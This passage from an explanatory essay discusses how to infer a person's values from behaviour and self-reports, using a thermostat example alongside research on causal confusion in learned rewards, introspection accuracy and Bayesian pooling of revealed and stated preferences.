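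(m · p + c · k) · g

On colder evenings she may save more gas, which makes g larger and changes her behaviour. But the savings in money and carbon grow in the same proportion, so observing her over a winter of varied temperatures tells us only the sum m · p + c · k. Her choices would correlate as strongly with the carbon saved as with the money saved.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that when systems learn from people's choices between chatbot answers, every combination of the relevant factors must have some chance of occurring in the data. This general condition is called positivity. When two factors are perfectly correlated, as in the woman's log, positivity is violated and nobody can separate their effects. When they are strongly but not perfectly correlated, separating their effects takes a large amount of data.

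### Changes that would separate the motives

The price of gas could fall while the emissions from each unit stay the same. In the earlier example, a cool evening saved 50 pence and one kilogram, the two savings together were worth 3.2 units to her, and the gap was 2.2. If the price halves, she saves only 25 pence. For a woman who cares only about money, the gap falls to 0.6, while for one who cares only about the climate it stays at 2.2. The fall in the gap equals 0.25 · m, so if the gap falls by 0.8, she values a pound at 3.2 units. Discomfort and habit cancel out in this subtraction as long as they stay the same. (How far a change in the dial should shift an analyst's probabilities is a matter for the estimate that combines behaviour with stated reasons.)

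The reverse change would measure her concern for the climate. If her supplier switched to a low-carbon fuel at the same price, she would save less carbon but the same amount of money. In either case, she has to know about the change. If she pays by direct debit and never looks at the tariff, the price could halve without affecting her behaviour, even if she is very thrifty.

In an experiment, a researcher decides which price each person faces, preferably at random. Random assignment across households shows how a lower price affects people on average. To learn about this one woman, the researcher would have to vary her price from week to week. Even then, nobody could observe what she would have done at the same moment at the other price, a limit that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note for causal inference in general.

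In a natural experiment, the price changes for reasons unrelated to the woman's values, such as a tax cut. A natural experiment is cheaper and more realistic, but other things may change at the same time. If gas is cheap because the winter is mild, the discomfort of a cool room has changed too.

Comparing people who chose different tariffs would be worse, because the thriftiest households are probably the most likely to look for a cheap tariff. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same problem with chatbots. Medical experts ask specialised questions that get answers full of jargon, and they like such answers more than other users do. A system that doesn't account for expertise may predict that jargon pleases everyone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for interventions in how researchers collect preferences, as well as more data.

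An interviewer can ask the woman whether she would still have turned the heating down at half the price, instead of changing her actual bill. Hypothetical questions like this are the only practical way to cover many combinations of conditions that she will never experience. But her answer is a prediction about herself, so it can be wrong in ways that her response to a real change in her bill cannot, and it depends on how the interviewer words the question.

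### Hard cases for the counterfactual test

All three methods rely on a counterfactual criterion. A consideration caused the action if the person would have acted differently without it, with everything else unchanged. The criterion works well when a single reason is responsible, but it has problems in three kinds of case.

Suppose the money saving and the carbon saving are each worth 3.2 units to the woman. The gap is then 3.2 + 3.2 − 1 = 5.4. If either one is removed, the gap is 2.2, and she still turns the heating down on about 90% of evenings. Taken strictly, the criterion implies that neither value caused her choice on a typical evening. That is absurd, because without both she would usually have chosen 20 degrees. A test that measures how often she acts does better, because removing one reason would produce about three lapses in 30 evenings where there had been almost none. Removing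 both reasons together is a clearer test. But neither test shows whether both reasons moved her on a particular evening, or whether one did and the other would have moved her only in its absence. That matters for identifying her operative reason, but hardly matters for predicting what she will do in a new flat.

A habit can outlast the reason it began. Perhaps she started turning the heating down 30 years ago because she was short of money, and has since forgotten why. She would not have formed the habit if she had never cared about money, but she would still turn the heating down at nine o'clock tonight if she stopped caring about it today. Thrift is therefore a cause of the habit and a distant cause of tonight's action, but it is not her operative reason tonight, so the log is better evidence of what she valued when she formed the habit than of what she values now.

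The remaining case is a woman who can't afford to heat the room to 20 degrees. She would choose the lower setting whatever she thought of thrift or the climate, so her choice is poor evidence that she values either, but she may still have acted for a reason. Davidson discusses a similar puzzle, which he credits to Harry Frankfurt, in which a person does something of her own accord that other forces would have made her do anyway. He concludes that her action still depends on her, because without her motives the same thing might have happened, but she would not have done it intentionally. If the woman turns the dial down to help the climate an hour before her meter credit would have run out, the room would have cooled anyway, but she had her own reason for cooling it.

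These cases require more than one change. The table shows what an analyst should expect if only one explanation is correct and the woman notices each change. "Up" means she turns the heating up, and "down" means she keeps it down.

| Why she chose 17 degrees | Gas becomes almost free | Gas becomes almost carbon-free | Both changes together | Her income rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | Up | Down | Up | Down |
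| Care for the climate | Down | Up | Up | Down |
| Both, each enough alone | Down | Down | Up | Down |
| Both, neither enough alone | Up | Up | Up | Down |
| Habit | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| No money for a warmer room | Up | Down | Up | Up |

An analyst who tried only the price cut might mistake habit for concern about the climate, because neither responds to price. He might also mistake poverty for thrift, which would be a worse error for a government designing fuel subsidies. Each explanation predicts a different row of results, but a real woman may have several causes at once, and even a habit may fade after months of cheap gas.

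### Causal confusion in learned behaviour

Machine-learning researchers have shown what happens when a program learns from correlations and then has to act on what it learned. The two best-known demonstrations are several years old and use systems that are small by current standards, but the researchers knew the true causes, which nobody knows for a person.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by copying an expert's actions from video in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the program drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, because it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

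They tested the idea on five simulated tasks: two control problems and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two programs of the same design on the same demonstrations, but one could also see the expert's previous action. Both made almost no errors in predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations held back from training. When the programs had to perform the task themselves, the one with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other program but played worse.

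An expert's previous action is a good predictor of the next one because consecutive situations are similar and call for similar actions. In one of the control problems, two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, while the irrelevant previous action carried 0.654. Picking causes by strength of association would have ranked the previous action above one of the true causes. In the heating example, yesterday's setting may be the best single predictor of tonight's, even if the woman weighs her reasons afresh every evening. A model that relied on it would predict her log well but wrongly represent her behaviour as habit.

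To address this problem, De Haan and colleagues trained a program that could use any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the task and kept the one that earned the most reward. On the two control problems, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped on those problems, but not on the Atari games.

They acknowledged that they had tested the solution only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that the misleading variable in these tests was added to the data by hand. There is some evidence that the problem also arises when nobody adds such a variable. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to drive in a realistic video game. The program given the car's past path predicted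 held-out driving better than the program without it, but drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions rather than 3.38. The collision figures varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that learning a reward function to infer what someone wants is no less vulnerable to causal confusion than copying their behaviour. They simulated three robot tasks, each with a known true reward, and used that reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. A neural network learned a reward function from the comparisons, and a robot then learned to maximise it. Another robot learned from the true reward as a baseline.

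| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward functions gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the robots did not cause the failures. In most of the feeding attempts, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two are equal while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

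Missing information was even more harmful. When the network could observe everything the comparisons depended on, the feeding robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When it could not observe the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the failure came from how the reward was inferred. Similarly, a heating log usually lacks the woman's beliefs about cost and carbon, which are causes of her choice.

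Errors in the simulated user's comparisons also made the robots perform much worse, and this was hard to predict from the accuracy of the learned reward. An analyst who checks a model of someone's values only against more of the same behaviour faces the same risk.

### Causal reward learning since 2025

More recent work tries to build the distinction between causes and correlates into the reward function. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model for chatbots that separates the factors that determine an answer's true reward from those that don't, such as its length, and filters out the latter. The theoretical analysis in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs of answers that differ only in one causal attribute, much like cutting the price of gas while holding emissions constant. Rewriting an answer is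 much easier than changing a household's tariff. Engineers can also often say in advance that length should not matter, whereas an analyst of the heating case has no grounds for dismissing either thrift or care for the climate as a distraction, since both are respectable reasons.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use stated reasons to choose between possible explanations of a preference. In their example, a person teaching a robot always prefers that it pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. These comparisons are consistent with a preference for large boxes or for red ones. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", it is clear that the preference is for large boxes.

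The method represents each attempt by the robot as a list of numbers, and a language model turns the stated reason into a list of the same length. The method then splits each attempt's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it. Training pushes the first part to account for the person's preference between two attempts. In a stricter version, the second part must give both attempts the same reward, while a looser version only requires it to matter less than the first. The looser version suits cases where the stated reason may be incomplete, as when a woman mentions her bill but also cares somewhat about the climate.

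Hwang and colleagues tested whether the learned reward still worked when they swapped the colours of large and small objects. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of the comparison methods when such correlations changed, and up to twice the performance when robots used the rewards in new tasks. Both figures are best cases, not averages. The method also assumes that the stated reason caused the action. If the woman says "for the climate" but acted because of her bill, training would push the model towards the wrong cause, and nothing in her log would correct the error.

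## How far people's stated reasons can be trusted

When the woman says she turned her heating down to save money, she is making a causal claim about her own mind. Psychologists have tested many such claims, usually by changing something that affects people's choices and checking whether they mention it. Some results suggest that asking people why they act is close to useless, while others suggest that people know a good deal about how they choose. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked about different things.

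### Causes that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied that it mattered when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had this effect, but thought shoppers might habitually hold off on choosing the first items they see.

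In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it, which may have been true without explaining the answer.

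People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Readers who were shown the description only afterwards predicted almost the same effect.

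This last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people answer such questions by applying general theories about what causes what. Their answers will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A gas bill is a very plausible cause of turning down the heating, so the woman might name it whether or not it influenced her that evening. If she is only applying a theory that everyone shares, an analyst could have guessed her answer without asking.

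However, Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (Their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports.) Most of the influences they studied were also not things anyone would count as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that researchers have confused introspection about a decision process with knowledge of its psychological causes. A shopper could be right that she compared the stockings and judged the last pair best, but not know that its position affected her judgement. Similarly, the woman could be right that she wanted to save money, but not know that she thought of money only because her thermostat displays the cost. That gap in her knowledge should matter more to the thermostat's designer than to someone who wants to learn her values.

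### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. They repeated the experiment with 80 people in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) and found a similar overall detection rate.

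Some of the explanations could not have been true. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. Sincerely giving a reason that played no part in the action is called confabulation. Other explanations referred to the original choice, as when someone praised the woman's smile although the woman in the photograph now in front of him looked solemn. Many were too general to classify.

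Raters who did not know which choices were genuine found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped choices and those of real ones. An analyst therefore can't identify confabulated reasons by how confident or specific they sound. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports high-confidence confabulation when people have only weak internal evidence for a decision. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the opposite mistake: participants very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect movement.

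Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal even when nobody has swapped the photographs. The similarity between people's explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs is compatible with this but doesn't establish it. Participants may have described what they liked about the face in front of them. When that was the face they had chosen, the description could be a fair account of why they picked it.

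Choice blindness also affects moral opinions, which we might expect people to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including the two altered ones.

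Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, either at the time or afterwards. 69% accepted at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but even at the ends of the scale 31% of the reversals went undetected. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

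One response is that an attitude someone can reverse without noticing is not a real attitude. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this, because it would mean that half of the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. A less drastic explanation is that people often hold values on both sides of an issue. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety can argue sincerely for or against surveillance. If so, the reversals show that people have not settled how to rank their values, rather than that they have none. This would still make it hard to estimate a person's value ranking from a questionnaire.

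### Judgements without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience and keep it a secret. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts that most people say this was wrong but struggle to explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people make moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

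McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that for almost two decades the evidence consisted of one unpublished study with 30 participants. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the participants were University of Virginia students whose tasks included judging a story about cannibalism and considering whether to drink juice after someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it.

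Critics think the procedure creates some of the effect. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* explains that each time a participant gave a reason, the experimenter argued that it was invalid, until the participant had no more to offer. The critics also doubt that people regard the incest as harmless. Someone who believes such a relationship will end badly may have judged it wrong for that reason, even if they lose the argument with the experimenter.

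Royzman and colleagues tested this by offering participants possible reasons for their judgement, some about harm and some about breaking a norm. Many people readily endorsed them, and when the researchers excluded those people, dumbfounding effectively disappeared. McHugh and colleagues reply that this method wrongly excluded participants at a rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% under their own stricter criteria. Under those criteria, some dumbfounding remained that neither kind of reason could explain. Dumbfounding therefore seems real but less common than Haidt suggested. The dispute also shows that people offered a list of reasons may endorse one because it sounds right, even if it had nothing to do with their judgement.

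McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify taboo acts as wrong through repetition, without ever discussing why, until the classification becomes automatic. The woman with the thermostat may have learned as a child that wasting heat is wrong. If she can only say "it's just wasteful", she may still be expressing something she cares about, and asking her whether her reason is thrift or the climate could push her to invent one.

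### When people know how they chose

Strong recent evidence suggests that people can report what mattered to them in some choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person had actually given each attribute, then calculated how closely those weights correlated with the ones the person reported.

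The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, in which participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. About half of the participants in the two studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding such people reduced the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each one all of a single participant's choices, and paid them for accurately estimating that participant's weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants therefore knew something about their choices that the observers could not work out by watching, even though the participants were not paid for accuracy. This is encouraging for value inference, because an analyst with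 a behavioural record is in much the same position as the observers.

Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the likely explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011) describes a theory that people interpret their own thoughts much as they interpret other people's, but with extra evidence such as inner speech and mental images. Either explanation would make it worth asking the woman, because an analyst can't hear her inner speech.

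The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Morris and colleagues blame some of the poor results from the 1970s and 1980s on researchers' assumption that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of their own participants chose that way. The rest used shortcuts, such as considering which home was better on each attribute but not by how much. Participants reported these shortcuts less accurately than they reported weights. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

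Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers measured many individual differences, including how well people said they understood themselves, but none predicted accuracy. The task was also artificial, since real choices rarely come with a table of attributes and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues add that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know about their biases or admit to them.

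The result is also hard to apply to the heating case. Morris and colleagues could check people's reports because they had varied the attributes enough for the choices alone to reveal the weights. In the woman's old house, the savings in money and carbon always rise and fall together, so the log can't show how she weighs them. Her answer is especially useful for that reason, but we can't use the log to check it.

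### Timing, process and manner of asking

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a general account of when reports are accurate. They argued that people can report information they are paying attention to at the time. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can therefore give a useful record of the steps. If a researcher asks much later, or asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer. This would explain why shoppers could not report the effect of an item's position on their choice.

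How accurately people report their reasons seems to depend a good deal on the kind of process they are describing. People did well when Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had looked at and deliberately weighed, and badly when Nisbett and Wilson asked about position or word associations. The studies measured accuracy in different ways, so we can't compare them to find how large the difference is. The participants who reported their weights did so after 100 choices, which suggests that a short delay does not ruin people's reports of things they paid attention to.

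Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces on 30 students, but added a guided interview after one of the three swapped choices. The student got the photograph back face down. The interviewer asked the student to think back to the moment when the two photographs appeared, then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer avoided suggesting answers and never asked "why", because Petitmengin and colleagues believe that this question leads people to justify themselves.

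Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after the guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it, though the numbers of trials vary slightly within the paper. These figures include some doubtful cases in which students identified the photograph only after hearing about the trick. If we count only immediate detections and the clearest later ones, the rates are 68% and 19%.

The difference is large, but the experiment doesn't show that the style of questioning caused it. The guided interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, while the ordinary explanations took a minute at most. Students in the guided interviews also had to recall the face before they saw the wrong one, which may have been enough to fix it in memory. The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer had not hinted at what the faces looked like. A student who detects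 a swap has remembered which face she chose, but she could still be wrong about why she chose it.

### Three sources of false reasons

A person may give a false reason because she cannot tell what caused her behaviour, wants to look good, or constructs a reason afterwards. These failures are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Even a perfectly honest person could give the wrong reasons for their behaviour if they lacked access to the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson describe work by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. Latané and Darley asked their participants about this in every way they could think of, and the participants persistently denied that other people had influenced them. Asking them to be more candid would not help if they had never noticed the influence.

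But some of these participants may have wanted to look good. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people have a motive to deny that something as trivial as the presence of others affected whether they helped. In the heating case, the woman may know that she acted to save money, but say "for the climate" because her visitor cares about it. Privacy should reduce this problem, though it will not stop her from flattering herself. Explaining one's own conduct involves judging oneself, and *Moral judgment as information processing* notes that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning concerns judgements about oneself. People like to believe that they are smarter, healthier and more socially desirable than they are.

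The people who explained swapped photographs constructed their reasons afterwards. They had no obvious motive to lie, and they had not made the choice they were explaining, so they could not have failed to detect its cause. *Stranger than Fiction* describes how an inaccurate explanation can also lead people to adopt other badly founded beliefs. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the reversed moral opinions might have lasted if they had not told participants about the trick. If someone asks the woman in June why she kept her house cool in January, she may base her answer on what she has come to care about since.

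These failures can combine. If she can't remember why she turned the dial down, she will have to construct a reason, and she may well choose one she is proud of.

### What a constructed reason can still reveal

The psychologist Fiery Cushman has argued that rationalisation, which means constructing a reason for an action after the fact, can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms guide a lot of behaviour without reasoning, but they often contain good information. For example, a habit may have lasted because it had good results. When someone works out which beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, she turns this information into a form she can reason with. Suppose a woman has forgotten that one of her habits began when she was short of money. If she concludes from the habit that she must be thrifty, she has recovered something true about its origin,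 and she may apply it when she next compares tariffs.

Some critics reply that people rationalise mainly to protect their reputation or self-image. If so, the reasons they construct will be the most presentable ones, rather than those that best capture what they have learned from their habits. Others point out that rationalising a bad habit can entrench it, and some suggest that rationalising makes people more predictable rather than better informed.

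Both sides could be right about different cases. Cushman's argument applies only when the action comes from the person's own history, so it doesn't support the explanations of swapped photographs. Those participants were explaining a choice they had never made, which held no information to extract. The argument works better for the woman's habit, though the reason she constructs may be a good guide only to what she will value from now on, and not to what moved her last winter.

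### Statements as behaviour

The woman's answer is also behaviour, so the theorem that any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour covers what she says as well as how she sets the dial. A woman who hated saving money but kept failing to avoid it might also misdescribe her desires every time. She would then give the same answers as a thrifty woman, however many questions she was asked. To treat the answer as evidence of thrift, an analyst needs the normative assumption that people tend to describe their desires accurately, at least in some circumstances.

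Armstrong, who proved the theorem with Mindermann, has suggested making the assumption explicit. He starts with the models people use to judge themselves and each other, which are often only fragments, such as the thought that a friend is being silly. A privileged output is a statement that an AI system takes as roughly true of the speaker's internal model if the speaker makes it in specified circumstances. It can be about what people want or how rational they are. Statements about rationality would help to settle whether turning the heating up at nine o'clock was a lapse or a sensible decision. If the woman says the next morning that she gave in and regrets it, a system that privileges her statement can treat the change as a lapse.

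It is hard to specify the circumstances in which people's stated reasons can be trusted. Armstrong suggests that a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than someone with an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. That seems right, but his conditions mostly deal with the wish to look good. The shoppers who denied the effect of position had little to gain by it and would probably have told a computer the same thing. Psychology can therefore improve on Armstrong's example by adding conditions about what the person had noticed and how long ago.

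Researchers can use behaviour to test some stated reasons without assuming anything about what people want. An experimenter can establish that position affects choices by comparing how often people pick the pair in each position. Researchers could also test a woman's claim that she acted only to save money by seeing how she responds to a cut in the price of gas. But to conclude from her response that she wants to save money, they still have to assume that she usually acts to get what she wants.

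The evidence that people report their weights accurately depends on the same assumption, because Morris and colleagues estimated the true weights by assuming that participants tended to choose the homes they valued more. A participant who always chose the home she valued less, and reported weights that matched her choices instead of her values, would have received a perfect score for accuracy. The experiment can't rule this out, though hardly anyone will take the possibility seriously.

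If we accept the assumption, the experiments suggest trusting most the answers that the woman gives in private, soon after an evening when she weighed the options, about considerations she had in mind at the time. Her answers about habitual evenings or about influences she never noticed deserve much less trust. However, none of the experiments tested all these conditions together, and none looked at routine decisions in people's own homes.

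## Combining behaviour and stated reasons in one estimate

An analyst who partly trusts what the woman says about her heating can use Bayes' rule to weigh her answer against her behaviour. The analyst gives each possible explanation a probability, then adjusts them as evidence arrives, favouring the explanations under which that evidence was more likely.

### The terms of the estimate

For one action and one answer, the rule is

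P(v | a, u) ∝ P(v) · P(a | v) · P(u | v, a)

Here v is the value that motivated her, a is what she did and u is what she said about it. The sign ∝ means that the analyst works out the product for each value, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

P(v) is the prior, the probability of each value before any evidence about this woman. It might come from a survey of similar households. P(a | v) is the probability that she would act as she did if v were the value motivating her. It can be calculated with the formula for noisy rationality.

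P(u | v, a) is the probability that she would give this answer, and it reflects how reliable her report is. If she always reported correctly why she acted, she would never say "for the climate" after acting to save money, so one answer would be enough to identify her reason. Her answer would provide no evidence if she said "for the climate" whatever her reason. The term depends on the action because she is explaining something she did, and the same words should count for less when she acted out of habit.

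### The heating example in numbers

Suppose exactly one value motivated her, either thrift or care for the climate, and the analyst starts by giving each a probability of 0.5.

| Evidence | Probability under thrift | Probability under climate | Climate after this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She turns the heating down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| She says "for the climate" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| The price of gas falls and she stops turning it down | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.46 |

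The log has probability 0.9 under either motive, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. Her answer, "for the climate", has probability 0.9 if her motive is the climate and 0.3 if it is thrift, since a thrifty woman might say it to impress someone or because she has come to believe it. Each motive starts at 0.5, so the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for climate and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for thrift. The probability that her motive is the climate is therefore 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

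The price cut leaves the emissions from each unit of gas unchanged, so it weakens only the thrifty motive. Under noisy rationality, a thrifty woman who saves nothing by turning the heating down still does so on about 27% of evenings, so a probability of 0.7 that she stops would fit a very large cut. A woman who cares about the climate might stop for an unrelated reason, such as an illness, so her probability of stopping is set at 0.2. Multiplying the earlier probability of each motive by the probability of stopping gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for climate and 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for thrift. The probability of the climate motive is therefore 0.15 / 0.325, or about 0.46.

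Bayes' rule can combine behaviour and stated reasons without assuming that one overrides the other, though some researchers do adopt such a rule. For example, if a person's answer favours climate as her motive by 3 to 1 and her response to the price favours thrift by 3.5 to 1, together they slightly favour thrift. The order of the evidence makes no difference.

An unflattering answer would have been stronger evidence. If "for the climate" and "to save money" are her only possible answers, she says "to save money" with probability 0.7 when it is true and 0.1 when it is not. That answer is seven times as likely if her motive is thrift, so it would have raised the probability of thrift from 0.5 to 0.875.

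The model can only divide the probability between the explanations on its list. If she turned the heating down out of habit, or both to save money and to cut carbon, these figures are wrong however carefully the analyst chose them. The analyst can add habit to the list and estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be if habit were the explanation. To allow for mixed motives, the model needs to give weights to money and carbon instead of choosing between them.

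### Ten repeats of one answer

Suppose an app asks her the same question on ten evenings before the price falls, and she says "for the climate" every time. If the analyst treats the answers as independent, each one triples the odds in favour of climate, and after ten answers the odds reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

But a thrifty woman who has persuaded herself that she acts for the climate will give the same wrong answer every evening. If her answer never varies, ten answers are as probable as one: 0.3 if she acts from thrift and 0.9 if she acts for the climate. The estimated probability that she acts for the climate should therefore stay at 0.75.

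Most cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that each answer after the first has a 90% chance of merely repeating the previous one and a 10% chance of being a fresh report. The probability of another "for the climate" answer is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 if climate is the true reason and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if thrift is. Nine more such answers multiply the odds by (0.99 / 0.93)⁹, or about 1.76. The odds in favour of climate rise from 3 to about 5.3, and its probability rises from 0.75 to 0.84.

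Repeated observations of behaviour can also reflect a single decision. After the price cut, for example, deciding once to stop adjusting the dial would affect the log for every later evening. The analyst would learn more by combining kinds of evidence that are likely to be wrong for different reasons, such as one answer and one response to a new price, than by collecting more of either kind.

### How economists pool choices and survey answers

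Economists who forecast demand for transport have a problem similar to the one in the heating log. Travel time and cost often rise and fall together across real journeys, so records of actual trips (revealed preferences) may not show how travellers weigh one against the other. A survey can offer imaginary trips in which time and cost vary separately, but people's answers (stated preferences) may not match what they would do. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, use both kinds of data in one estimate. They assume that travellers give time and money the same weights in both settings, and add terms for biases that affect only the survey.

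One source may also be noisier than the other. The scaling approach that Bradley and Daly describe in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* allows each kind of data a different amount of unexplained variation. Noise makes every weight look smaller, so an analyst who ignored it could mistake careless answers for indifference.

The woman's log showed that 0.5m + c = 3.2, where m is the weight she gives to a pound and c the weight she gives to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Suppose she also answers a survey about imaginary tariffs, and her answers on their own suggest weights of 1.6 for a pound and 0.8 for a kilogram. With those weights, an evening's savings would be worth 1.6 units to her, half the figure from the log. The method attributes the difference to noise, keeps the survey's two-to-one ratio, and substitutes m = 2c into the equation from the log, which gives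 m = 3.2, c = 1.6 and a scale of 0.5 for the survey.

The estimate takes the ratio of the weights from the survey and their size from the log, and neither source could have supplied both. This uses all the data, so none is left to check the result. A price cut would provide a check. If the price halved, the gap under these weights would be 0.25 × 3.2 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.4, so she should still turn the heating down on about 80% of evenings. A very different figure would suggest that she doesn't act on the weights she expressed in the survey.

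Hensher (1999), in *Combining sources of preference data*, introduced the idea of testing whether stated and revealed choices come from the same process. A standard test is to fit each source with its own weights, then fit both with shared weights and a scale, and see how much worse the shared version fits.

The rail study by Morikawa and colleagues shows why the test is worth doing. A rail operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch to rail if it ran more trains with high-grade carriages. Four of its 26 daily trains already had these carriages and were always full. The researchers collected details of real trips and asked travellers to rank rail, bus and car under imagined changes to the service. They then estimated what an hour of travel was worth to business travellers.

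| Data | Number of choices | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trips | 255 | about 1,500 yen |
| Survey answers from bus and car passengers | 434 | about 400 yen |
| Both together | 689 | about 560 yen |

The survey's scale was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers were about as noisy as the real choices. All three estimates of the value of an hour are imprecise, because none of the estimated weights on travel time differed significantly from zero at the 5% level.

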